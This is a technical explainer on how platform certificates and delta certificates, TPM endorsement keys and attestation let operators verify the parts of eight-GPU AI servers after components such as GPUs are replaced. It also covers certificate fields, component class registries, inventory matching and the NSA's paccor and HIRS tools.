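# Platform Certificates and Delta Certificates for Replaced Server Components

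## What servers are made of, and how a machine proves its identity

A platform certificate is a signed statement, usually from a computer's manufacturer, that a particular machine contains a particular root of trust and, optionally, a listed set of parts. A root of trust is a hardware element, in most servers a security chip, that everyone has to assume works correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. A delta certificate is a signed statement of what someone has since added, modified or removed. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, publishes the format for both. The current version, 2.1, dates from January 2026.

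A platform certificate contains a list of a server's parts that the manufacturer has signed. A buyer can use it to check that the server delivered is the one that left the factory, with the same parts inside. When parts of an AI server fail and technicians replace them, the list goes out of date.

### The parts of an AI server

A typical AI server is one large chassis with eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. NVIDIA sells its own version, the DGX H100, and companies such as Dell and Lenovo sell similar machines with the same GPUs.

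Roughly half of the machine is an ordinary server. It has a motherboard with two general-purpose processors (CPUs), rows of memory modules (DIMMs) and a security chip. The other half is the GPU baseboard, a heavy circuit board with eight GPU sockets and the switch chips that link the GPUs to each other. The machine also has network cards, drives and a management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators restart the server, read its sensors and list its parts remotely. In the machine that Lenovo's *SR680a V3 User Guide* covers, the management controller is the XClarity Controller, and a separate switch board carries data between the components.

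The same server part can have more than one number. According to Lenovo's *Remove an H100 GPU*, the GPU in the second socket is numbered slot 24 in the management controller and module 2 in NVIDIA's software tool. Anyone comparing two parts lists has to know which numbering each one uses.

Manufacturers sort parts by who may replace them. Lenovo's *Parts list* for an eight-GPU server has two tiers of customer-replaceable units. The customer is responsible for installing tier 1 parts, and may either install tier 2 parts or ask Lenovo to do it. Only trained service technicians may install the rest, which Lenovo calls field-replaceable units (FRUs). NVIDIA's similar list of parts that a DGX H100 customer may replace includes memory modules, drives, network cards, power supplies and even the security chip, but not the GPUs, the GPU baseboard or the CPUs.

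| Part | What it does | Who normally replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard | Carries the CPUs, memory and security chip | Technician |
| CPUs | Run the operating system and feed the GPUs | Technician |
| GPU baseboard | Holds the GPUs and links them | Technician |
| GPUs | Do the AI computation | Technician |
| Management controller | Remote control and monitoring | Technician, usually with the board that carries it |
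| Memory modules | Working memory for the CPUs | Customer |
| Network cards | Connect the server to others | Customer |
| Drives | Store the operating system and data | Customer |
| Security chip | Holds keys and signs reports | Customer in the DGX H100; elsewhere it varies |

Both groups of parts are normally replaced in the data center. For a GPU, Lenovo's *Rear H100/H200 GPU replacement (trained technician only)* requires a technician certified by Lenovo's service arm. For the baseboard, Lenovo's *Remove the GPU baseboard* requires two people and a lifting device that can support up to 181 kg. For a server with the older A100 GPUs, Dell instructs the technician to leave the GPUs on the baseboard and replace the assembly as a unit, so a single repair can change the board and every GPU on it.

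Usually only the failed part goes back to a depot, but sometimes the whole server does. NVIDIA asks customers to get a return number for any system or component they send back, and to install only the replacement NVIDIA supplies. *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support page from the GPU server builder Exxact, describes this kind of exchange as the most common fix for a GPU that has actually failed. Exxact often ships the new card before the old one comes back, to shorten the outage, so the customer may have both for some days.

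Newer designs let customers replace fewer parts themselves. For the rack-scale DGX GB200, NVIDIA lists only the power supply modules, the module that manages them, and the cache drives as customer-replaceable. If this trend continues, the manufacturer's technicians or contractors will do a larger share of repairs, and they are better placed than most customers to sign a record of what they did.

### Signatures and certificates

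A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature over a document, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the document. Changing a single character makes the check fail. A certificate is a signed document in which the signer vouches for something, most often that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. The organization that signs it is a certificate authority (CA). Someone who checks certificates needs only a few "root" public keys, because a root can sign a certificate for an intermediate CA, which signs one for the device. The checker follows this chain back to the root. A specification from the Open Compute Project, which develops shared hardware designs for data centers, lets devices with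 little storage leave out the intermediate certificates, which the checker then has to obtain some other way.

A valid signature shows who signed a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text was true when it was signed or is still true a year later.

### The TPM and its endorsement key

The security chip in most servers is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds keys and signs reports about the machine. It can be a separate chip or a protected function inside a larger one. Version 2.0 TPMs are now common in servers, according to US National Security Agency guidance summarized in Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases TPM guidance* (2024).

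A TPM's endorsement key (EK) distinguishes it from other TPMs. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024), a public draft of a standard that has since reached version 2.7, defines the EK as a key pair whose public half anyone can read from the chip and whose private half must never leave it. The TPM derives the EK by a fixed calculation from its seed, a large random number unique to that chip, so it produces the same key every time unless someone replaces the seed. The manufacturer may allow replacement on personal computers, for example to wipe a machine's identity during refurbishment, but on servers the seed has to be permanent because the machine's identity depends on it.

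The EK normally comes with an EK certificate, in which the maker of the TPM or of the whole machine vouches that the public key belongs to a genuine TPM. Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation* notes that every TPM ships with an EK but only some ship with a certificate for it. Without a certificate, whoever checks the machine needs a list of known EKs from another source. Microsoft's *TPM attestation* describes a cloud service that uses such a list. The device vendor reads the public EK during manufacture or final testing and uploads it, and the service later admits only devices on the list.

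Reading out a public key proves nothing by itself, since anyone can copy it. The proof comes from a challenge that only the holder of the private half can meet. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) sets out the usual exchange, which goes like this:

1. The server sends a certificate authority its EK certificate, together with the public half of an attestation key, a second key that the TPM will use to sign routine reports.
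2. The authority checks the EK certificate, picks a random secret, encrypts it with the public EK and sends the result to the server.
3. The server passes the encrypted secret to its TPM. The TPM decrypts it only if the attestation key is loaded in the same chip, and the server sends the decrypted secret back.
4. If the secret is right, the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

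The secret is too long to guess and new each time, so an attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier exchange. The second key exists mainly for privacy. If the EK signed everything, its signatures could be used to track a person's laptop permanently, and the Trusted Computing Group advises against this on laptops. Servers are meant to be uniquely identifiable, so the group's draft allows their EKs to sign directly.

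The challenge is reliable only if the TPM's code is sound. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) describes two flaws that could let an attacker with privileged access decrypt messages meant for the EK or obtain credentials for a false key. Several vendors have released fixes.

The other limit is that a correct answer to the challenge shows which TPM responded, but not which machine that TPM is in. This limit matters more for replaced parts, and no software update removes it. NVIDIA's *Motherboard Tray* explains that customers can reach the TPM in a DGX H100 by removing the tray that holds the motherboard. The Trusted Computing Group leaves the question of whether this is "the expected TPM in the expected device" out of its guidance on the challenge and refers readers to platform certificates.

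### Who vouches for what

Remote attestation is the general name for this sort of checking: a machine provides signed information about itself, and someone elsewhere decides whether to trust it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, give the standard vocabulary. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) adopts most of it. In terms of an AI data center, the roles are these:

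- The **attester** is the server. It produces *evidence*, signed claims about its own hardware and software.
- An **endorser** is a party, typically a manufacturer, that signs claims *about* the server. These are *endorsements*.
- The **verifier** weighs the evidence against the endorsements under an *appraisal policy*, its rules on whom to believe and which differences to accept.
- The **relying party** acts on the verdict. One of the examples that Birkholz and colleagues give is a company that releases an AI model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed.

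Another party, the *reference value provider*, supplies the values that a healthy machine's evidence should contain, such as the fingerprint of an approved firmware version. One company can fill several of these roles, and a data center operator that checks its own servers may well be both verifier and relying party.

A machine can sign its own evidence, but it still needs endorsements. A root of trust cannot produce meaningful evidence about itself, as the Trusted Computing Group points out, so somebody outside the machine has to vouch for it. The EK certificate does this for the TPM. Endorsements can also cover facts that the machine cannot report, for example that the factory permanently disabled a debugging mode.

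Platform certificates and delta certificates are also endorsements under the Trusted Computing Group's classification. The fit is slightly loose, because a verifier compares the certificate's list of parts (the component list) with the list the machine reports about itself (the inventory), much as it would use reference values. But the classification captures the important point that a verifier can rely on the component list only as much as it trusts whoever signed it. Any entity can issue a platform certificate, and the verifier's policy determines which issuers it accepts.

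Birkholz and colleagues use the term *composite device* for a machine whose trustworthiness depends on several parts that each produce evidence. One of these parts, the lead attester, collects the evidence and passes it on. Their example is a large network router with a main slot and many other slots. An eight-GPU server can work the same way if its GPUs can prove their own identity, which recent ones can do through a protocol called SPDM. Many other parts cannot, so for these the verifier depends on what the rest of the machine reports.

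### One failed GPU

Suppose a data center buys a Dell XE9680, a server with eight H100 GPUs, and it arrives with a platform certificate listing all eight by serial number. On delivery, the operator's verifier challenges the TPM, checks the certificate and compares the component list with the inventory, and everything matches.

Some months later one GPU fails. A technician follows Dell's repair steps, removing the GPU fan cage, loosening ten screws, sliding the GPU tray out of the back of the chassis, lifting its cover and unscrewing the failed GPU. The technician then puts another H100 in the empty socket, and the server starts up and runs normally. It would presumably pass the 20-minute stress test that NVIDIA recommends after servicing its own machines.

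Then the verifier checks the server again. The challenge succeeds because the TPM is the same one, and the signature on the platform certificate is still valid because the certificate hasn't changed. Seven GPUs match the certificate's list, but the eighth has a serial number that isn't on it. If the manufacturer had left out serial numbers, which are optional, the verifier would find the eight H100s it expected and would not detect the swap. The Trusted Computing Group warns about stale evidence, meaning a report that a later update has made out of date. Here the server's report is current, but the manufacturer's endorsement, the platform certificate, is out of date.

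The mismatch looks the same whatever its cause. The new GPU may be an authorized replacement, fitted with approval from someone the verifier's policy allows to give it. Or it may be a substituted part, fitted without that approval, such as a worn second-hand card, a card with altered firmware, or a genuine H100 swapped in so that the original could be taken elsewhere. A verifier that rejects every mismatch will reject servers that were legitimately repaired. If it instead accepts any GPU of the right model, it no longer checks which individual GPUs are in the server.

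A delta certificate is meant to let a machine still be verified after a part is replaced. Someone signs a statement that a GPU with a new serial number has replaced the old one in this machine, and the verifier compares the machine's inventory with the amended list. The signer could be Dell, the data center, or the technician's employer, and the verifier has to decide beforehand which of them to trust.

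## What a platform certificate says and how it is tied to one machine

A verifier can compare a server's parts only with what the issuer put in the certificate, and the format lets the issuer decide much of what to include. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), version 1.1, lists the fields and states which are mandatory. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 have since restructured the component list, so the detailed rules in version 1.1 may not be current.

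### The fields

| Field | What it contains | 2020 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate serial number | A number unique among the issuer's certificates | Mandatory |
| Holder | A reference to the EK certificate of the machine's TPM | Mandatory |
| Issuer | The name of whoever signed | Mandatory |
| Platform manufacturer, model, version | Text chosen by the manufacturer | Mandatory |
| Platform serial number | The machine's own serial number | Optional |
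| Security assertions | Claims about the root of trust | Optional or recommended |
| Component list | The machine's parts | Optional |
| Validity | Start and end dates | Mandatory |
| Policy reference | A pointer to the issuer's rules for issuing certificates | Optional or mandatory |
| Revocation pointers | Web addresses for checking whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate | Optional |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over all the other fields | Mandatory |

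Two rows show two statuses because the 2020 text is inconsistent. For example, its overview makes the policy reference optional, but its format definition makes it mandatory.

The platform serial number identifies the machine, while the certificate's own serial number identifies only the certificate. The group requires the platform serial number where a company wants to set up its machines remotely. Such a company knows its machines by the serial numbers in its purchase records, and the certificate connects each number to a TPM. Customers must be able to see the number so that a technician can compare it with the label on the chassis. If Dell left it out, the certificate would tie the TPM to an XE9680 without showing a technician which one.

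The certificate gives the manufacturer, model and version as plain text, so software that compares the text won't match "Dell" with "Dell Inc." The issuer can also include the manufacturer's number from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which is unique worldwide.

The security assertions concern what the group calls the trusted building block and do not cover the GPUs. The building block is the part of the root of trust outside the TPM, normally the first code to run at startup and the code that starts the TPM. An issuer can state that it passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, or meets a certain level of FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules.

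The policy reference leads to a web page where the issuer explains in plain language how it issues certificates. One manufacturer might scan every GPU in the finished server while another copies the numbers from the build order. Their certificates would look the same, so the policy is the natural place to find out how much checking was done before signing.

### How the certificate points to the TPM

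An ordinary platform certificate contains no key for the machine. Its holder field refers to the TPM's EK certificate by two values, the name of that certificate's issuer and its serial number. A verifier follows the reference like this:

1. It checks the signature on the platform certificate and follows the chain up to a root that its policy accepts.
2. It reads the holder field and finds the EK certificate with that issuer name and serial number. The machine may supply it, or the verifier can fetch it elsewhere. strongSwan's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0*, for instance, shows how to download EK certificates for Intel's firmware TPMs from an Intel web server.
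3. It checks the signature on the EK certificate, normally the TPM maker's.
4. It challenges the TPM, using the public key in the EK certificate.

If every step succeeds, the TPM that responded is the one the issuer meant. No step involves a GPU, a memory module or the chassis. The verifier must rely on the issuer's statement that these parts were in the same machine as the TPM, and that statement covers only the day of signing. The Trusted Computing Group advises issuers to satisfy themselves that the platform contains the TPM before they issue a certificate, but this depends on factory procedure, which the verifier can't test.

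If someone moved the TPM into a different XE9680 and copied the certificate across, all four steps would still succeed. The verifier would detect the move only if the issuer had included the serial numbers of the machine and its parts in the certificate, and the verifier also compared them with the hardware.

The reference is also easy to break by accident, because it identifies the EK certificate, not the key. If the TPM's maker reissues the EK certificate under a new serial number, the holder field no longer matches, even though the chip and its key are the same. This is presumably why the group counts reissuing an EK certificate as a reason to revoke a platform certificate.

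A TPM can also have several EKs, each with its own certificate, but the holder field can reference only one. References to the others go into an extension that issuers must mark as critical, so software that can't interpret it must reject the whole certificate.

### One entry in the component list

In the 2020 wording every entry needs three things: a class, a manufacturer and a model. The class is a code for the type of part, together with the name of the component class registry that defines the code. The issuer can then add:

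- a serial number
- a revision
- the manufacturer's worldwide number
- one or more network addresses
- a flag for whether the part is field-replaceable
- a link to the part's own platform certificate

The US National Security Agency's paccor tool makes platform certificates. It comes with NSA Cybersecurity's *Tutorial* for a minimal component, which gives a sample entry for a CPU. The entry has a class code, a maker and model, the serial number CPU-0001, revision A1 and a field-replaceable flag set to true.

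That flag is either yes or no, so it can't record Lenovo's distinction between customer-replaceable and technician-only parts. It also doesn't authorize anyone to replace a part. In an AI server, most entries would have it set to yes, even the one for the GPU baseboard.

The 2020 text defines network address types for Ethernet, wireless networks and Bluetooth but not for InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters. An issuer would have to identify an InfiniBand card by its serial number.

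Issuers can build a tree of certificates by linking each one to the certificates of the parts it lists. A server's certificate could link to one for the GPU baseboard, which could in turn list the baseboard's GPUs. The link can include a hash of the lower certificate's signature, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone substituted another certificate. A verifier works down the tree, checking each certificate. This requires the makers of the parts to issue their own certificates, and a GPU's certificate is only a statement unless the GPU can prove that it is the one described.

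The 2020 text classes the entire component list as "not security related", so an issuer can leave it out and still produce a valid certificate. The label probably reflects the certificate's original job, which was to help a certificate authority decide whether to trust a TPM. The choice of memory modules hardly matters for that decision. But the label fits poorly with a passage in the same text about using the tree to confirm that a machine's parts are unchanged since it was built. The Trusted Computing Group's summary of version 2.1 gives the list more prominence. It describes the certificate as asserting "a specific set of components" and connects the list to recent calls for a hardware bill of materials, an itemized record of what a product is made of.

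The list's usefulness for repairs depends mostly on the serial numbers. Without them, the verifier can still detect an empty socket, an extra card or a cheaper model in place of an H100, but not a worn H100 in place of a new one or GPUs swapped between two servers.

If a certificate leaves out serial numbers, the operator can replace a part with another of the same model without causing a mismatch or needing new paperwork. An issuer can also decide part by part, for example including serial numbers for GPUs but not for fans. A buyer who wants to track individual GPUs should therefore ask in the purchase contract for the certificate to include their serial numbers. A matching serial number is weaker evidence than a correct answer to a cryptographic challenge, because anyone can read the number printed on the part.

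### Attribute certificates and key certificates

Platform certificates come in two forms. A key certificate is the usual kind of certificate. It certifies a public key and can include other facts. An attribute certificate contains no public key and attaches facts to the holder of another certificate, in this case the EK certificate.

The Trusted Computing Group considers an attribute certificate justified when the facts have a different lifecycle from the key. In an AI server, for example, the EK should last as long as the TPM, perhaps for the whole life of the server, while the list of GPUs may be out of date within months. If both were in one certificate, correcting the list would mean issuing a new certificate for the key, and anything that had stored the old one would need an update. With separate certificates, the list can be amended, usually with a delta certificate, and the EK certificate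 stays as it is.

Separate certificates also let each company vouch for what it knows, the TPM's maker for the chip's authenticity and the server's manufacturer for what it put in the chassis. If the key certificate also contained the component list, one company would sign for both, which would suit a sealed device whose parts nobody replaces.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.1

The Trusted Computing Group published version 1.0 in January 2018 as the *TCG Platform Attribute Credential Profile*. It reworked part of an older document for TPM 1.2, the previous generation of the chip. A component entry already had a manufacturer, a model and an optional serial number, but no class, so software had to guess from the name whether an entry was a drive or a network card.

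Version 1.1 (April 2020) added the class, the tree of certificates and references to more than one EK certificate. It also introduced the delta certificate, so for the first two years the format had no standard way to record a changed part. The group dropped the key certificate form from this version because it considered it redundant, but brought it back in version 2.0.

Version 2.0 followed in July 2024. The Trusted Computing Group had used a set of slides, *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (2024), to invite people working on hardware bills of materials with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to comment on the draft by the end of January 2024. Version 2.1, released on January 27, 2026, seems to be a modest revision, at least for the component list. NSA Cybersecurity's *Which Spec Version?* groups 2.0 and 2.1 together because they share the same structure.

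The main change in the 2.x versions is the trait. In version 1.1 an entry is like a form with a fixed set of boxes, and recording a new kind of fact means redesigning the form. In 2.x an entry is a list of traits, each of which is one labeled fact. NSA Cybersecurity's *All Classes and Interfaces* reproduces the definition. Every trait has a code for the type of data, a code for the kind of information, a code for the registry to match it against, and the value itself. The available types include:

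- a country of origin
- a public key
- a complete certificate
- a FIPS 140 level
- the motherboard's security features, such as detection of physical tampering

NSA Cybersecurity's *Tutorial* for a full platform applies traits to an ASUS laptop. The entry for its solid-state drive has a class code, a string of hardware identifiers and a model number, but no serial number, although the laptop itself has one. This is a teaching example and not evidence of what manufacturers do, but it shows that a component list can be correct and still fail to identify the individual drive.

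For AI servers, the most promising trait is the public key. If an entry includes a GPU's public key, the verifier can challenge the GPU to prove it holds the matching private key, whereas it can only read a serial number.

The 1.1 syntax requires a class, a manufacturer and a model in every entry. The 2.x syntax is more flexible and by itself requires only at least one trait per entry. Two issuers could therefore describe the same H100 with different traits, and a verifier would have to recognize both descriptions.

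Old and new certificates will also coexist for years, since a server delivered in 2022 with a 1.1 certificate will probably keep it until it is scrapped. NSA Cybersecurity's *Credential Specification Version Attribute* explains that issuers can record the profile version in the certificate as three integers, so software can determine which rules apply. An issuer can also wrap a complete 1.1 entry inside a single trait. Converting 2.x data to the older format is harder, and NSA Cybersecurity warns that some of it has no exact equivalent there.

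The current profile also accepts roots of trust other than a TPM. The 2020 text covers only machines with a TPM, but the Trusted Computing Group's summary of version 2.1 refers to one or more roots of trust and gives DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) as an example. With DICE, a chip derives identity keys from a built-in secret and its firmware. This needs less hardware than a TPM, so it suits smaller chips on a server's boards.

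### Validity, revocation and quantum computers

The Trusted Computing Group does not expect a platform certificate to expire during the machine's normal life. EK certificates can last longer. The Intel certificate that strongSwan prints is valid from September 2019 until the start of 2050.

Because expiry is so distant, an issuer can end a certificate early only by revoking it. The 2020 text lists four reasons for revocation: a compromised certificate authority, a replaced TPM, a replaced EK and a reissued EK certificate. A replaced GPU is not one of them, because the group uses delta certificates for configuration changes.

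A verifier can learn of a revocation by downloading the issuer's list of revoked certificates or by querying the issuer's online service about one certificate. The group prefers the online service when both are available. The pointers to the list and the service are optional in the 2020 wording. If an issuer leaves both out, the verifier has no standard place to look and may keep accepting a revoked certificate.

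The signature must also stay secure for the certificate's long life. RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the usual kinds today, are secure against ordinary computers at proper key sizes, but a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. An attacker with such a computer in 2040 could sign a false platform certificate in the manufacturer's name and date it 2026. The signature would verify and the dates would look right. An operator that stored the original certificate on delivery would be better protected, since the forgery wouldn't match the stored copy.

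The profile lets issuers choose between algorithms. Verifiers must support the algorithms in the Trusted Computing Group's registry, so the profile doesn't need a new version when an algorithm is added. For US national security systems, *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for Certificates* (Jenkins, 2026), a draft from the NSA, requires certificates, revocation lists and online status responses to use ML-DSA-87, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers.

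The draft fits AI servers poorly in one respect. It requires every certificate to contain a public key, which attribute certificates don't have. Attribute certificates are the best form for a machine whose parts change, but they fall outside the draft's rules unless the NSA or another body extends them.

A stronger signature on the platform certificate would not be enough, because if the TPM still has an RSA endorsement key (EK), the same attacker could compute its private key and pass the challenge without having the chip. Version 1.07 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* addresses this by specifying EK certificates for ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method of encrypting secrets. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* reports that the group now distinguishes "PQC-ready" TPMs, which already implement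 version 1.07, from "PQC-upgradable" ones, which could do so after an update. An upgraded TPM would need a new EK and a new EK certificate, neither of which the existing platform certificate references. The 2020 wording allows a delta certificate to add such a reference.

### What server makers have to supply

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Requirements for Certificates and RIMs* (PRCR), dated January 13, 2026, requires suppliers of business PCs and servers to provide a platform certificate and reference integrity manifests (RIMs), which are signed records of the measurements that correct firmware should produce. RIMs can cover the whole machine, individual components or both. A customer compares the hardware with the certificate and the firmware with the RIMs.

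PRCR replaces the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Integrity Measurement Specification* (2020), which covered only PCs. PRCR also covers servers, which is the change that matters for AI data centers. Previously, the profile described how to write a platform certificate, but the companion document on what suppliers should deliver did not apply to server makers.

PRCR defines what suppliers provide and leaves the tools for checking it to others. It is an industry specification, not a law, so buyers have to ask for compliance. Its stated purpose is to let customers check whether anyone modified a machine in transit and whether approved customizations, such as a reseller's, are authentic and traceable. Replacing a GPU two years after delivery falls within that purpose only if "approved customizations" includes repairs.

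### A certificate for one eight-GPU server

Here is an invented certificate for the Dell XE9680 whose GPU failed. All its numbers are made up, but the company names are real.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Form | Attribute certificate, profile version 2.1 |
| Certificate serial number | 70001 |
| Issuer | Dell |
| Holder | EK certificate number 5501, from the TPM's maker |
| Platform | Dell, PowerEdge XE9680, serial number SRV-0417 |
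| Validity | March 1, 2026 to February 28, 2046 |
| Revocation pointer | Address of Dell's online status service |

The component list has one entry for each part. The table groups identical parts to save space.

| Class | Manufacturer and model | Serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard | Dell, XE9680 motherboard | MB-2001 |
| CPU (2) | Intel, Xeon | CPU-3001 and CPU-3002 |
| GPU baseboard | NVIDIA, HGX H100 | GBB-4001 |
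| GPU (8) | NVIDIA, H100 | GPU-1001 to GPU-1008 |
| Memory module (32) | Samsung, 64 GB | MEM-5001 to MEM-5032 |
| Network card (2) | NVIDIA, ConnectX-7 | NET-6001 and NET-6002 |
| Drive (2) | Samsung, 960 GB | DRV-7001 and DRV-7002 |
| Power supply (6) | Dell, 2800 W | None |

The entries contain no public keys and no links to the parts' own certificates, so the verifier has to identify each part by its model and serial number. A technician can replace a power supply with another of the same model without causing a mismatch, but a replacement H100 with the serial number GPU-1009 would match none of the eight GPU entries.

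## How a verifier compares the component list with the machine

When the XE9680 arrives, the operator wants to know whether the parts listed in its certificate are the ones in the chassis. Comparing the component list with the inventory is simple, except that two programs often describe the same part in different words.

### The steps

1. The verifier checks the signature on the platform certificate and follows the chain up to a root that its appraisal policy accepts.
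2. It looks up the certificate in the issuer's revocation list or online status service, and does the same for any intermediate certificates in the chain.
3. It challenges the TPM and confirms that the TPM's EK certificate is the one that the holder field references.
4. It collects the inventory from the machine.
5. It normalizes the two lists, which means converting names, codes and spacing to a common form.
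6. It looks for a part to match each entry in the component list. An entry with a serial number matches only the part with that number. An entry without one matches any part of the same class, manufacturer and model that no other entry has claimed.
7. It reports missing parts (entries with no match), extra parts (parts with no entry) and changed parts (a missing part and an extra part of the same class).

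If the machine has delta certificates, the verifier checks those too and amends the component list before step 6.

A verifier should compare parts only after the first three steps succeed, because until then the list could have been written by anyone about any machine. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dell tool for servers that works in this order. If the signature, the chain or the challenge fails, the tool reports a failure without comparing any parts.

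Suppose GPU-1004 failed in the XE9680 and the technician replaced it with GPU-1009. GPU-1004 is then missing and GPU-1009 is extra. Because both are H100s, the software can pair them and report one changed GPU, but the pairing is a guess. If the technician had replaced two GPUs, the software couldn't determine which new one replaced which old one, because an entry in a version 1.1 certificate has no field for the slot. For the same reason, moving two GPUs between sockets in the same server causes no mismatch.

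An "extra" component may have been in the machine from the start, because issuers decide which parts to list. If Dell had listed the GPUs but not the memory, all 32 memory modules would count as extra. To avoid reporting such parts, the verifier has to know which component classes the issuer meant to cover.

### Where the inventory comes from

No single place in a server holds a complete list of its parts, so software has to combine several sources.

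Firmware, the code that starts the machine, builds a set of tables called SMBIOS (System Management BIOS) and leaves them in memory for the operating system to read. The tables describe the chassis, motherboard, CPUs and memory modules. Computer makers fill in some of the fields with the firmware vendor's tools, and Microsoft advises them to plan the contents in detail first. Other values come from the parts themselves. For example, the firmware normally copies each memory module's manufacturer code and serial number from a small chip on the module.

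GPUs, network cards and most drives in an AI server connect through PCIe, the standard high-speed link between a CPU and its add-on devices. Every PCIe device has a block of configuration data with numbers for its vendor, model, revision and class. Software can use these numbers to recognize an H100, but not to tell one H100 from another. PCIe also has an optional serial number field, but the number in it may not match the one on the label. Software may have to get a GPU's serial number from NVIDIA's driver or the management controller instead.

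The computer sends each drive an "identify" command, and the drive returns its model, serial number and firmware version. The format depends on whether the drive uses the ATA, SCSI or NVMe command set. NVMe is the usual one for fast drives in servers.

The management controller keeps its own inventory. It reads many parts over separate wiring, and an operator can fetch the list over the management network even when the operating system isn't running. That makes it the best source when the operator doesn't trust the software installed on the server. The other sources usually depend on a program running under the operating system with administrator rights, and anyone else with those rights could alter the program or its output.

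### The four registries

A component class registry is a rulebook for writing an entry. It lets the issuer convey how it collected the information, as the Trusted Computing Group puts it, so that a verifier can collect the same information in the same way. The group has published four:

| Registry | Source of the values | Parts it suits in an AI server |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fixes only the code for the type of part | Any |
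| SMBIOS-based | Firmware tables | Motherboard, CPUs, memory modules |
| PCIe-based | PCIe configuration data | GPUs, network cards |
| Storage | Drive queries | Drives |

The issuer chooses a registry for each part and includes its code in the entry. One certificate can use all four.

The general registry, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023), is the least strict. It has a code for GPUs, 00010006, but lets the issuer decide how to write the manufacturer, model and serial number. The class can also vary, since an issuer may list the same chip as a "CPU" or a "General Processor".

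For drives, the Trusted Computing Group's *Storage Component Class Registry* (2024) gives a rule for each field. Here is how the rules would apply to drive DRV-7001 in the XE9680, assuming it is an NVMe drive that reports a plain serial number but neither of the two longer identifiers the registry also calls for. The model and firmware names are invented.

| Field | Rule for an NVMe drive | Resulting value |
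|---|---|---|
| Class | 02, then the PCIe class code | 02010802 |
| Manufacturer | PCIe vendor number, subsystem vendor number, and the maker's number from the IEEE, a standards body | 144D:144D:002538 |
| Model | Model text without trailing spaces | SAMSUNG 960GB |
| Serial number | Global identifier, serial number and NVMe name | :DRV-7001: |
| Revision | NVMe version and firmware version | 00010200:FW01 |

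The colons around the serial number show where the two missing identifiers would go. The result is hard for a person to read, but two programs that follow the rules should both produce it.

### A mismatch that nobody caused

Suppose Dell had written the drive's entry from its purchase records, under the general registry, as "Samsung" with the serial number "DRV-7001". The operator's tool reads the drive under the storage registry and gets "144D:144D:002538" and ":DRV-7001:". A program that compares text finds no match in either field, so it reports one drive missing and one extra, although the server still has its original drive.

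A better verifier reads the registry code in the entry before it collects anything. If the code is for the storage registry, it applies the storage rules. If the code is for the general registry, it needs its own table that matches "Samsung" with 144D.

Differences can still arise when both sides use the same registry. PCIe devices store numbers with the low byte first, so Samsung's vendor ID, 144D, sits in the configuration data as 4D 14, and a tool that doesn't reverse the bytes will print "4D14". The Trusted Computing Group requires the usual reading order and capital letters, but warns developers of verifiers that its specification on measuring firmware allows the reverse order. ATA drives swap each pair of characters in their text, so the serial number AB12 arrives as BA21. The registry's rules drop padding spaces for ATA and NVMe drives but keep them for SCSI drives. The registry's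 explanatory notes and its rules also assign the same two SCSI identifier formats to opposite fields, so two programmers who read it carefully could still write tools that produce different results.

Class codes can be mismatched in the same way. Many classes in the general registry come from SMBIOS, but with different numbers. For example, 4 means a SCSI controller in the SMBIOS list of onboard devices but an Ethernet controller in the general registry. A tool that copied the SMBIOS number without converting it would report a network controller where the certificate lists a storage controller. The Trusted Computing Group has also moved the management controller from the memory category to the controller category and deprecated the old code, so an older certificate and a newer tool can classify the same chip differently.

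Other mismatches come from real but harmless changes. For example, a routine firmware update changes a drive's revision, so the revision no longer matches the component list even though the drive is the same. An appraisal policy could reasonably ignore the revision field when checking whether anyone replaced a part, and leave firmware to a separate check.

These errors matter because each certificate has many entries. The sample certificate for the XE9680 has 54, so if one entry in a thousand failed to match even though the part was unchanged, a delivery of 1,000 such servers would produce about 54 false alarms before any repairs. In practice, naming errors are more likely to repeat across every server of one model, which makes them easier to recognize. If 1,000 servers all appear to lose the same two drives on the same day, the tool is probably at fault. Operators should resolve these errors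 at delivery, because after a year of repairs it will be much harder to tell a naming error from a changed part.

### paccor and HIRS

Besides paccor, the NSA maintains an open-source tool for checking certificates, HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up).

Creating a platform certificate starts with three small programs that collect hardware data, one each for SMBIOS tables, PCIe devices and drives. According to NSA's *Collect hardware data with the component class registry libraries*, each program follows the matching registry, and the user can combine their output into one file. The user then gives paccor that file, the machine's EK certificate, a policy reference and a signing key, and paccor produces the signed platform certificate. The tool supports versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 of the format and writes version 1.1 by default, according to NSA's *paccor*.

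HIRS consists of a central server and a program called the provisioner, which runs on the machine under test. The provisioner reads the EK certificate from the TPM, gathers details of the hardware, firmware and operating system, and sends everything to the server. The server checks the EK certificate and the platform certificate, then compares the manufacturers, models and serial numbers listed in the platform certificate with those the provisioner reported. It can also compare firmware measurements with the manufacturer's signed reference values. If the machine passes, the server issues a certificate for the TPM's attestation key, which other systems can require before they admit the machine. An administrator can turn each check on or off.

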